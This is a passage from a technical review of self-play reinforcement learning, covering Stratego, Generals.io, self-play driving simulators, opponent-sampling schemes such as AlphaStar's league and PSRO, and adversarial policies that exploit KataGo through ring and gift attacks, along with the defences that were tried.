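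The match was a somewhat harder test for Ataraxos than most, because Niemeijer knew it would play a fixed strategy throughout. He could try an idea in one game and repeat it in the next if it worked. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. The three-week series gave Niemeijer time to think, but 20 games allow only a few experiments. As far as the match archive shows, he also had no copy of the program to practise against.

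Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). A second neural network estimates the identities of the opponent's pieces. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements from this network, simulates what would follow from each candidate move, and chooses based on the results. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos needed roughly one thirty-fourth as many training games as DeepNash and played better. Ataraxos searches during play and DeepNash does not, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better self-play and how much from search.

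InternetUA also reports results against a wider range of opponents. Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against participants in the 2025 Stratego world championship who challenged it. The same design beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, a shorter version, and the best existing bots at dou dizhu. Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, so the two-player guarantee does not cover it.

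### Generals.io and the plainest form of self-play

The programs with the strongest records in complicated video games had elaborate training set-ups. OpenAI Five played against past versions of itself and received frequent rewards for intermediate achievements, while AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, trained in a structured league of opponents. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) asked whether an agent could do without such a set-up. Their agent learned the one-on-one version of Generals.io, an online war game, by playing only against its current self. It received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no other reward and no human games to imitate.

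In Generals.io, two players gather armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Each sees only the squares near their own territory, plus a scoreboard with both sides' total land and troops. Both move at the same time, once every half-second. An untrained agent, moving at random, almost never finds the enemy general, so at first it would learn nothing from a reward for winning. Straka and colleagues therefore started the generals two to six steps apart and widened the gap in stages, up to 28 steps, as the agent improved. Without a step like this, self-play would have stalled for the same reason as in the Goofspiel experiment with the long walk.

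After seven days of training on four GPUs, they froze the agent and entered it on the game's public ladder for two months. It ran on a laptop and chose each move directly from its network, so search does not complicate the result. Its record was as follows, with the games against the two top players extending slightly beyond the two months:

| Opponents | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rated opponents | 1,147 | 82.5% |
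| Humans rated below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |
| Humans rated 100 or more | 158 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa | 256 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 50 | 64.0% |
| Human.exe, a rule-based bot | 13 | 100% |
| zero v3, an earlier learning agent | 23 | 95.7% |

Mithraaaa and shimatetsu were the two highest-rated humans. The agent led all ten weekly rankings during its stay. Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's ratings from the period's 173,776 ranked games under six settings, and the agent came first each time, though the certainty of its lead varied. Under the setting that gives most weight to recent games, they estimated a 25% chance that some other player deserved a rating at least as high.

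The agent won 189 of its 256 games against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever. The agent never changed, so a trick that beat it once could have worked again, and the result would have been much closer if Mithraaaa had found a reliable one early on. A failed systematic search would be stronger evidence that no such trick exists. The win over shimatetsu is less secure, since the lower confidence bound on the agent's win rate is only 51%. Some of the agent's advantage may come from speed, because it can consider the whole board every half-second without tiring.

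Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates instead of the network from the final training step, reasoning that the average would still handle opponents that the latest version no longer met. From the 4,000th update on, the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint they tested, by 65 Elo points on average, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. This resembles the theory's recommendation to use the average policy instead of the last one, but averaging a network's parameters is different from averaging its strategies, and no convergence proof covers parameter averaging.

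The experiment shows that an agent can reach the top of a human ladder without training against a pool of past opponents. Straka and colleagues did not train a comparable agent with such a pool, and one might have done better.

### Driving among unfamiliar cars

Driving is a general-sum game with many players. Everyone wants to avoid a crash, but two drivers at a junction may both want to go first. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow. One neural network controlled up to 150 road users at a time, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. It trained over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any examples of human driving.

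All the agents shared a network, but they behaved differently because each received its own randomly chosen reward weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane and obeying signals. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each agent had access only to its own weights, so it had to cope with drivers whose habits it could not see in advance.

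Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy, without further training, on three benchmarks built by other groups. It outscored the best specialised program on each:

- CARLA uses routes of one to three kilometres with scripted hazards. The other vehicles follow fixed rules.
- nuPlan takes its starting situations from recordings of real traffic. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios.
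- Waymax also starts from real recordings. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, or about 0.4%.

The developers reviewed the Waymax collisions and judged that their policy could have avoided five. They attributed most of the rest to simulated traffic, which sometimes swerved into the car, or to scenarios that began with vehicles already overlapping. The developers were judging their own system, but the benchmark clearly produces some spurious crashes. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that it registers collisions in 0.61% of scenarios even when the test car repeats what the recorded human driver did.

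Gigaflow's figure of more than three million kilometres between incidents comes from a simulation in which the policy drove among copies of itself, so it is not evidence about outside opponents. The benchmarks also contain no human drivers who react to the policy. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars start from recorded positions, but versions of the Intelligent Driver Model then control them. This model is a simple formula that speeds a car up towards a target speed and slows it down as it nears the car in front.

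Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, argue that such tests are too easy, because a simple program that follows its lane and checks for collisions gets competitive scores on nuPlan's most widely used test set. They selected 1,000 scenarios with a lot of interaction from real recordings and varied the program that controlled the other cars. A driver scores zero in any scenario where it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise its score depends on how smoothly it drives and how well it keeps to its lane. The table compares their self-play driver with PDM, a leading rule-based driver, on a scale from 0 to 100.

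| Test driver | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |

SMART is a neural network that imitates human drivers, while the recorded cars repeat their original movements whatever the test driver does.

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play drivers overfit to their training opponents and fail to generalise. The table supports the first claim better than the second. IDM and recorded traffic are harder in general, since PDM, which did not learn from any opponents, also scores lower in them. The comparison is clearest in SMART traffic, where PDM scores slightly higher than in self-play traffic but the self-play driver's score falls by almost a fifth. Some of the self-play driver's skill evidently depends on the other cars behaving like copies of it. Even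 so, it scores far above PDM in every kind of traffic, so much of what it learned carries over. It also trained with a single simple reward and without Gigaflow's variety of driving styles, so Gigaflow's policy may not show the same drops in score.

Gigaflow's success, like that of Pluribus, is informative because no theorem guaranteed it. Agents from one training run could have settled on private customs for merging or giving way, and then crashed into cars with different customs. This probably did not happen more often partly because the designers supplied some of the most important conventions themselves. They rewarded agents for keeping to their lanes and penalized them for running red lights or stop signs. The benchmark traffic follows the same rules, so the agents did not have to invent them through self-play.

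The results of Sisask and colleagues illustrate what can happen when a convention is missing. They trained smaller networks in a similar way to Gigaflow's on a map of Tartu, Estonia, for at most 630 simulated years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Their policies scored about 30 out of 100 on the main CARLA routes, where Gigaflow's scored 93. Many of the failures did not involve other drivers, and the difference in scale makes it hard to isolate any one cause. But in some cases, when the policy pulled out to pass a car and met oncoming traffic, both vehicles braked and stayed there because neither would give way.

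Sisask and colleagues did not reward their policy for yielding at stop lines. They then tested two copies of it in 63 encounters, with one car on a main road and the other arriving from a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, contrary to the traffic rules. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. The copies had a workable way to decide who went first, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

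## Experiments that vary the training opponents

Match results measure the performance of a whole system, so they rarely show how much its training opponents contributed. The Generals.io agent, for example, had no comparison version trained against a varied pool of opponents. Controlled experiments change the training opponents while keeping the game and the network the same.

### What a training opponent contributes

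One argument for self-play is that an agent learns most from an opponent of its own strength. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, using a small language model and six games, including Connect Four and Liar's Dice. The model played 1,000 rounds of each game against a random player, a copy of itself, or a search program set to one of six strengths. It won 57% of the time against the random player, about half the time against its copy, and between 5% and 35% of the time against the search program.

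They then trained the model on the moves from each set of games and tested it against the random player, the strongest search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Games against the copy produced the largest improvement. Lopsided games contained less variety, because the stronger side kept winning in the same way. Duplicating moves from the games against the weakest search program, to match the amount of self-play data, made the results worse. The copy stayed fixed throughout the experiment, so the benefit came from equal strength and not from facing an opponent that changes.

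A changing opponent should help for a different reason, which is that the learner cannot rely on the opponent's habits for long. But a learner that plays only against its latest version can forget how to beat earlier ones. Suppose, in rock-paper-scissors, that the first version plays rock and each later version learns the best reply to the one before it. The fourth version plays rock again, which beats the third version's scissors but loses to the second version's paper. However long this continues, the latest version loses to one of the three actions, so its worst-case score is −1 if a win counts 1 and a loss −1.

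Now suppose each new version plays the best reply to the average of all earlier versions, and switches moves whenever two replies are equally good. Starting from rock, the agent plays paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, and so on. Of the first 150 versions, 49 play rock, 50 play paper and 51 play scissors. An agent that picks one of these versions at random before each game loses at most 1/150 of a point per game on average, whatever its opponent does. The newest version alone can still lose a full point per game.

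### How the methods choose opponents

Current-policy self-play, the naive form, needs no stored copies, and the developers can train on the decisions made in every seat.

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) describes a rule for checkpoint self-play that picks the latest checkpoint as the opponent with probability p and otherwise picks uniformly among the older ones. Raising p gives the learner stronger but less varied opponents.

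Fictitious self-play chooses opponents from all past versions of the learner with equal probability, which approximates the averaging in the rock-paper-scissors example. The exact form of this procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In practice, the learner plays many games against old versions that it beats almost every time.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced prioritised fictitious self-play to reduce this waste. If x(B) is the learner's chance of beating checkpoint B, the probability of drawing B is

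P(B) = f(x(B)) / [ sum over all checkpoints C of f(x(C)) ]

where f is one of the two weightings, (1 − x)ᵖ or x(1 − x). The exponent p controls how strongly the first weighting favours hard opponents. Suppose the learner beats three checkpoints in 90%, 50% and 10% of games. Fictitious self-play draws each a third of the time. With (1 − x)², the shares are about 1%, 23% and 76%, so the learner mostly practises against the opponent that beats it. With x(1 − x), they are 21%, 58% and 21%, so it mostly practises against its equal.

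Uniform sampling trains the agent for good average results, whereas the first weighting trains it for better results in the worst case. An unusual strategy that beats the learner gets a large share of the games, even if only one checkpoint among hundreds plays it. However, a checkpoint that the learner always beats gets a weight of zero. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, point out that a learner that wins every game in its first encounter with an opponent would never meet that opponent again, so nothing would reveal if it later forgot how to win. They added a small constant to every probability to prevent this.

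Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, calculate the mixture of opponents from a table of results:

1. Play every pair of policies in the pool against each other and record the average payoffs.
2. Treat the table as a small game and solve it, usually for a Nash equilibrium, which assigns each policy a probability.
3. Train a new policy to be the best response to opponents drawn with those probabilities.
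4. Add it to the pool and return to step 1.

In rock-paper-scissors, paper and then scissors are added to a pool that starts with rock, and the equilibrium of the payoff table is then to play each a third of the time. Three policies are enough for this game, but in a large game each new policy requires a long training run.

### AlphaStar's league

In the war game StarCraft II, a plan that beats one strategy often loses to another. An agent that trains only against its past versions may not face the strategies most dangerous to it, because it may never have tried them. DeepMind's AlphaStar therefore trained in a league with three kinds of agent, all of which started from a network that imitated human players.

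- Main agents are the ones intended for use. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past players in the league, with prioritised sampling. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that they had forgotten how to beat.
- Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. When one beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league. The exploiter then started again from the human-imitating network.
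- League exploiters looked for strategies that beat everyone in the league, past and present. They also left frozen copies behind, and had a 25% chance of starting again each time.

Exploiters do not need to be good all-round players. A main exploiter is useful even if it has only one trick that beats the main agents, because they then have to learn to counter it. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) contrasts league training, in which the main agent has to beat every agent in the population, with PSRO, which trains against a subset chosen using game theory.

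The full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Over 44 days it produced almost 900 frozen players. The final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. These ratings came from anonymous matches, which Vinyals and colleagues note do not measure how an agent performs against someone who plays it repeatedly to find a weakness.

Smaller experiments on one map, with one of the game's three races, tested what each part contributed. The first four rows of the table use only main agents and vary the sampling rule. The last two add exploiters to the mixture in the fourth row.

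| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |
| The same, plus main exploiters | 1,693 | not reported |
| The same, plus both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | not reported |

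Playing only the current version gave almost the same rating as the mixture, but the agent forgot much more. At a typical point in training, it won only 46% of games against at least one past version. Playing only past versions largely prevented forgetting but slowed learning so much that the rating was 250 to 380 points lower. The mixture achieved a high rating with little forgetting.

Exploiters added another 284 points, which on this scale corresponds to winning about 76% of games against the league without them. Part of this gain may come from the larger number of agents, each of which generates its own games, rather than from better coverage of weaknesses. The league with exploiters also had an advantage in the test because it had trained with agents like those it faced: 20 of the 57 test opponents were league exploiters from the full training run. The others were 20 early main agents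 and 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies, such as an early attack with flying units.

Human data mattered even more than exploiters. Without it, the rating was 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in bot. The human games helped the agents learn to play at all, so the difference does not measure the value of varied opponents alone. But much of the league's variety also came from these games, because main agents were rewarded for following building plans sampled from them and penalized for straying too far from a network trained to imitate humans. AlphaStar's success is therefore weak evidence that a league could discover the same range of strategies without human data.

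### Fixed opponents

Big 2 is a four-player card game in which the first to get rid of all their cards wins. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained agents against their current policy, a mixture of their current policy and up to 20 checkpoints, or three copies of a rule-based player called Smart. Each agent then played 1,000 games against each of three scripted players. Random chooses any legal move, Greedy plays its weakest legal combination, and Smart also considers which cards to save for later. An agent as good as its three opponents would win 25% of games.

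| Learning method | Training opponents | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO | Checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO | Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Current policy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Checkpoints | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

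PPO is a standard policy-gradient method, and Monte Carlo Q estimates the value of each move from the final scores of complete games. With both methods, agents that trained against their current policy did best against all three players. They even beat Smart more often than agents trained only against Smart did.

Patwa suggests that because Smart always plays the same way in the same situation, every game passes through a narrow set of positions, and the learner gets little experience of others. Old checkpoints are more varied, but they make mistakes that the learner has already learned to exploit, which weakens the learning signal.

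Another possible explanation is the amount of data. Every agent trained for 320,000 games, but under current-policy self-play the learner controlled all four seats and learned from the decisions in each. Against Smart, it learned from one seat per game, so the current-policy agents had about four times as many decisions to learn from as the Smart-only agents. They also had more than the checkpoint agents. This is a practical advantage of self-play, but it doesn't show that the current policy is a better opponent. The evidence against checkpoints is also weak for PPO. None of the three differences exceeds about 1.5 standard errors, and those errors don't account for variation between training runs, since each result comes from a single run.

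In *Reinforcement Learning in the Game of Othello*, Van der Ree and Wiering (2013) trained small neural networks to play the board game Othello, either by self-play or against one of three fixed programs, and tested them against the same programs. Q-learning and its close relative Sarsa did best when they trained against the program they would face in the test. TD-learning, which learns the value of positions instead of moves, did best with self-play.

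The Othello result is limited evidence against self-play, because an agent that trains and tests against the same program only has to learn a best response to that program. The experiment does not show whether that response works against other opponents. The result also conflicts with the Big 2 result for Smart. With enough games and exploration, training against Smart should produce a best response to Smart, so Patwa's agents may have stopped training too early.

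In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied transfer to other games. They trained a four-billion-parameter language model on tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker, either by self-play or against a fixed expert. The tic-tac-toe expert was a search program, and the poker expert played an exact Nash equilibrium. Scores in the table range from 0, the worst performance observed, to 100, the best possible. For competitive games, they are averages over moving first and second.

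| Test game | Tic-tac-toe, self-play | Tic-tac-toe, fixed expert | Kuhn poker, self-play | Kuhn poker, fixed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 53.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 0 |
| Kuhn poker | 38.8 | 46.0 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Connect Four | 22.8 | 13.0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Leduc poker | 43.0 | 41.5 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 0 |

Training against a fixed tic-tac-toe expert produced a better tic-tac-toe player than self-play did, as in the Othello study, though the expert was also one of the two test opponents. The expert-trained model did much worse than the self-play model at Connect Four and both versions of Hanabi, but better at Kuhn poker.

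The model trained against the poker expert scored zero in every other game, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to overfitting. But a model that had learned only narrow poker tactics would probably still win an occasional game of tic-tac-toe, so the training may have damaged its ability to produce usable moves at all. An equilibrium opponent is also unusually hard to learn from. Every action that belongs to an equilibrium strategy has the same average reward against it, so the learner cannot tell from the rewards how to balance those actions.

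These scores measure how well a model handles new games, which is different from handling new opponents in a game it knows. They support the claim that self-play builds general skill, but they are only indirect evidence about how a model handles unseen opponents.

### Varying the opponent and the map

An opponent's difficulty can depend on the map. For example, a player who hides behind corners is harder to beat in a maze than in an open field. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore designed MAESTRO to choose past opponents and maps together. For each past version of the agent, it stores the maps with the highest estimated regret, which is the gap between what the agent earned and what it could have earned. It then favours the opponents whose stored maps have the highest regret.

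"MAESTRO: Open-Ended Environment Design for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" compares its training method with six combinations of older ones, pairing each of three rules for choosing opponents (current policy, fictitious self-play and prioritised sampling) with each of two rules for choosing maps. In LaserTag, where two agents hunt each other on a grid, each method trained ten agents. These agents then played those trained by the other methods on 13 hand-designed maps that none had seen. The second test used a two-car racing game, with five agents per method and 21 Formula 1 tracks.

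In LaserTag, agents that trained against their current policy led early on, but MAESTRO overtook them and had the best overall results by the end. It also did best in the racing comparison. Replacing its rule for choosing opponents with uniform or prioritised sampling made it worse in LaserTag, so the choice of maps alone does not explain the gain. The test opponents were new to each agent, so these results are better evidence of transfer than results against a training partner would be. But the opponents all came from closely related training methods, and a human might have played quite differently.

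### Why the results differ

Varied opponents helped in StarCraft and LaserTag but seemed to slow learning in Big 2, probably in part because of differences in training time. Patwa's runs took between 7 and 13 hours on a laptop, while each LaserTag agent trained for about a week on a graphics processor. Early in training, an agent learns little from playing its old versions because they are so weak. In the racing game, Samvelyan and colleagues used plain self-play for the first 400 updates, even in methods designed to use past opponents, because a nearly random driver is a poor training opponent. If they had stopped the LaserTag experiment early, its results would also have favoured training against the current policy.

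The value of training against old checkpoints also depends on the game. If strategies form cycles, an old checkpoint may play the strategy that beats the current one, but if newer versions beat all older ones, old checkpoints are just weaker opponents. In AlphaStar's league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Part of the difference arose because there were more exploiters, but a pool of main agents would still have contained few of the cycles that the game allows. Nobody has made a similar count for Big 2, so it is unclear how much its players could gain from remembering old strategies.

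Testing against only a few opponents can also hide the benefits of variety. Patwa's three scripted players do not look for weaknesses, so an agent that had forgotten how to answer some strategy would do no worse unless one of them happened to play it. In AlphaStar's experiments, the current policy looked almost as good as the mixture by rating alone, and only the games against past versions revealed the forgetting. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) gives a more extreme example from a repeated hiding and seeking game. A language model trained by self-play gained about 27 points per match against a simple rule that repeats winning choices and changes losing ones, but lost about 11 per match against GPT-5.4.

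Testing agents against even a large set of ordinary opponents may not reveal how exploitable they are. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) compared training methods in a simple fighting game whose attacks and blocks counter one another much as rock, paper and scissors do. They trained five agents with each method and played 2,400 games between each pair of methods. Prioritised sampling beat every other method on average, including two forms of PPO with current-policy self-play. The researchers then trained new opponents to beat each finished agent. Against these opponents, the agents trained with prioritised sampling were not significantly harder to exploit than the PPO agents, although five agents per method might be too few to detect a modest difference. A fourth method, which keeps the policy close to a running average of its past versions, also beat both forms of PPO head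 to head, but its agents lost most consistently to the specially trained opponents.

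## Opponents trained to beat a fixed self-play agent

Researchers can search directly for a trained agent's worst case by freezing the agent and training a new opponent only to beat it. AlphaStar's exploiters did something similar during training, but here the frozen agent cannot learn a counter. Researchers call the frozen agent the victim, the new opponent the adversary, and the strategy the adversary learns an adversarial policy.

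The adversary's results set a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If the adversary wins 90% of its games, the best possible opponent would win at least as many. An adversary's failure to win any games proves little about the victim's robustness, since longer training might have produced an adversary that wins.

The adversary must also obey the rules of the game. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes a different kind of attack, in which the adversary removes some of the agent's available moves. Self-play agents in small poker games and several other environments were vulnerable to this attack, but an ordinary opponent could not carry it out.

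Adam Gleave and others trained adversaries in 2020 against the simulated humanoids of Bansal and colleagues, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). Those humanoids performed below human level, so stronger agents might have resisted such attacks. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

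### How the adversary learns

Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by self-play and searches before each move, using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. Its developers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with almost the same method, except that it played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Anyone who can run a copy of the program can do this, because it requires running the network on any position but not reading its weights.

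An untrained adversary would lose every game to a superhuman program, so training started against an early, weak version of KataGo that did not search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a later version, and eventually to versions that used more and more search.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules it had trained with. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used about 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They trained a second adversary against this version, and it found a much more serious flaw.

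### The ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty.

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group around a few of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it first, which Tseng and colleagues say an amateur would do virtually every time, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring and therefore the game.

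Nobody has established exactly why. David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from each point to its neighbours. People in a line can count themselves this way, each adding one to the total and passing it on. In a circle, the total comes round again and people get counted twice. The network may similarly count liberties that a ring does not have. Wu adds in Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, that rings are very rare in the training games, so the network applies rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups.

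With the early-passing rule switched off again, the second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It also won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary plays Go badly. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses even to amateurs. Some researchers had expected such cycles to fade as players get stronger, and Wang and colleagues' result is evidence against relying on that in Go.

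### Other programs and human players

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so an adversary trained against either program would probably win more often.

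Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public Go server, and even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. The versions and time limits differed, but Pelrine won while giving a handicap and Shin won while receiving one, which shows how little the attack depends on skill at ordinary Go.

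Other people have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. A human attacker doesn't need the victim's weights or its network's output, and so can learn the attack from an open program and use it on a closed one such as FineArt.

### Three defences

The obvious fix is to train the network on more ring positions. Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring attack is already under way. Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, explained that the network first improved in positions close to the capture, and that its evaluation of earlier positions could improve only later, as successive networks learned where those positions led.

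This training stopped the original adversary completely. But when Tseng and colleagues continued training an adversary against the defended program, it used a slight variation on the same attack to raise its win rate from 0% to 92%. The adversary's training used only 8% as much compute as the defended program's.

They also found a new weakness that involves no ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently expecting to take one back immediately. But the rules forbid any move that repeats an earlier position, so KataGo cannot recapture, and a group it had counted as captured survives. KataGo's network receives the forbidden moves as input, so it had the information needed to avoid the mistake.

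The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. About 18% of the defender's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. With a modest amount of search, the defender usually learned to beat each adversary it had met. The researchers then trained a new adversary from an early checkpoint that had never used the ring attack, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. The new adversary learned its own ring attack and won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits.

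That percentage somewhat understates the compute the attack needed relative to the defence, because the defender's total includes all of KataGo's original training. The nine rounds alone took about 6,600 GPU-days, and the new adversary took 1,401, about a fifth as much. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the original, undefended KataGo won 66% of games against the final defender.

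The third defence replaced the convolutional network used in most strong Go programs with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks process the board by building up from small neighbourhoods, as in Wu's explanation, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained theirs from scratch by self-play. It beat professionals in two of three games, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, without adaptation, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, an adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

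The transformer was a less demanding target than KataGo, with only 563 GPU-days of training compared with more than 20,000. The adversary's training used more than four times as much compute as the transformer's, but most of that went into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting the attack to the transformer took less compute than training the transformer. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust than a purely convolutional network but still vulnerable to ring positions.

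### What extra search does

The table gives results from both research teams and lists the adversary's compute as a percentage of the defender's total training compute. The adversary always used 600 visits per move.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits | Adversary's compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, June 2022 | Ring | 10,000,000 | 10% | 72% |
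| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 5% | 81% |
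| After nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |

Search lowers the adversary's win rate in every comparison, but by very different amounts. Increasing KataGo's search from 512 to 4,096 visits stopped the new adversary almost completely. When the ring attack was used on the May 2024 network, KataGo still lost more than half its games with sixteen times as much search. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's December 2023 network is superhuman at 64 visits, so a program can be far stronger than any human in ordinary play and still search too little to withstand these attacks.

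Search helps most when the consequences of a mistake appear quickly. The gift attack takes only two or three moves, but a ring can become impossible to save long before the opponent captures it. Until the search reaches the capture, it relies on the same network that misjudges the ring.

### The position in late 2026

The seeded training has continued, and Wu told Go Magic in March 2026 that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, number of liberties and the groups fighting around them, so there are too many combinations to cover by adding examples.

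In summer 2026 KataGo also released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they play better and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but this is evidence about ordinary positions, not adversarial ones. The vision transformer's losses give some reason to doubt that a new architecture alone would remove the ring weakness, although the new networks are much stronger than that one. Training a new adversary against them would test this. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their attacks' win rates may not apply to the current program.

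### Is self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. They note that Go programs from several developers share it and have two obvious things in common, convolutional networks and AlphaZero-style self-play. The transformer was vulnerable too, which leaves self-play as a likely cause. In their account, an agent that plays only against opponents of equal strength, with the same way of judging positions, has little reason to explore and can get stuck with a flawed rule.

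This is an argument by elimination, and it does not rule out other causes. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the fault may lie with deep learning more generally, or that a much deeper transformer might not have it. They suggest PSRO and DeepNash's method as possible remedies but did not try them. A direct test would train the same network with the same compute under ordinary self-play and under a more varied regime such as one of these, then attack both equally hard. The closest thing to this test is McDonald and colleagues' small fighting-game experiment, in which prioritised sampling did not significantly improve robustness.

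The success of the seeded positions supports one part of the diagnosis, that KataGo had trained on too few rings. After training on more, it evaluated most of them correctly. But the shortage comes from training on normal play, and self-play is only one way to produce that. Rings are also rare in games between strong humans, so a network trained only on human games might well have the same gap.

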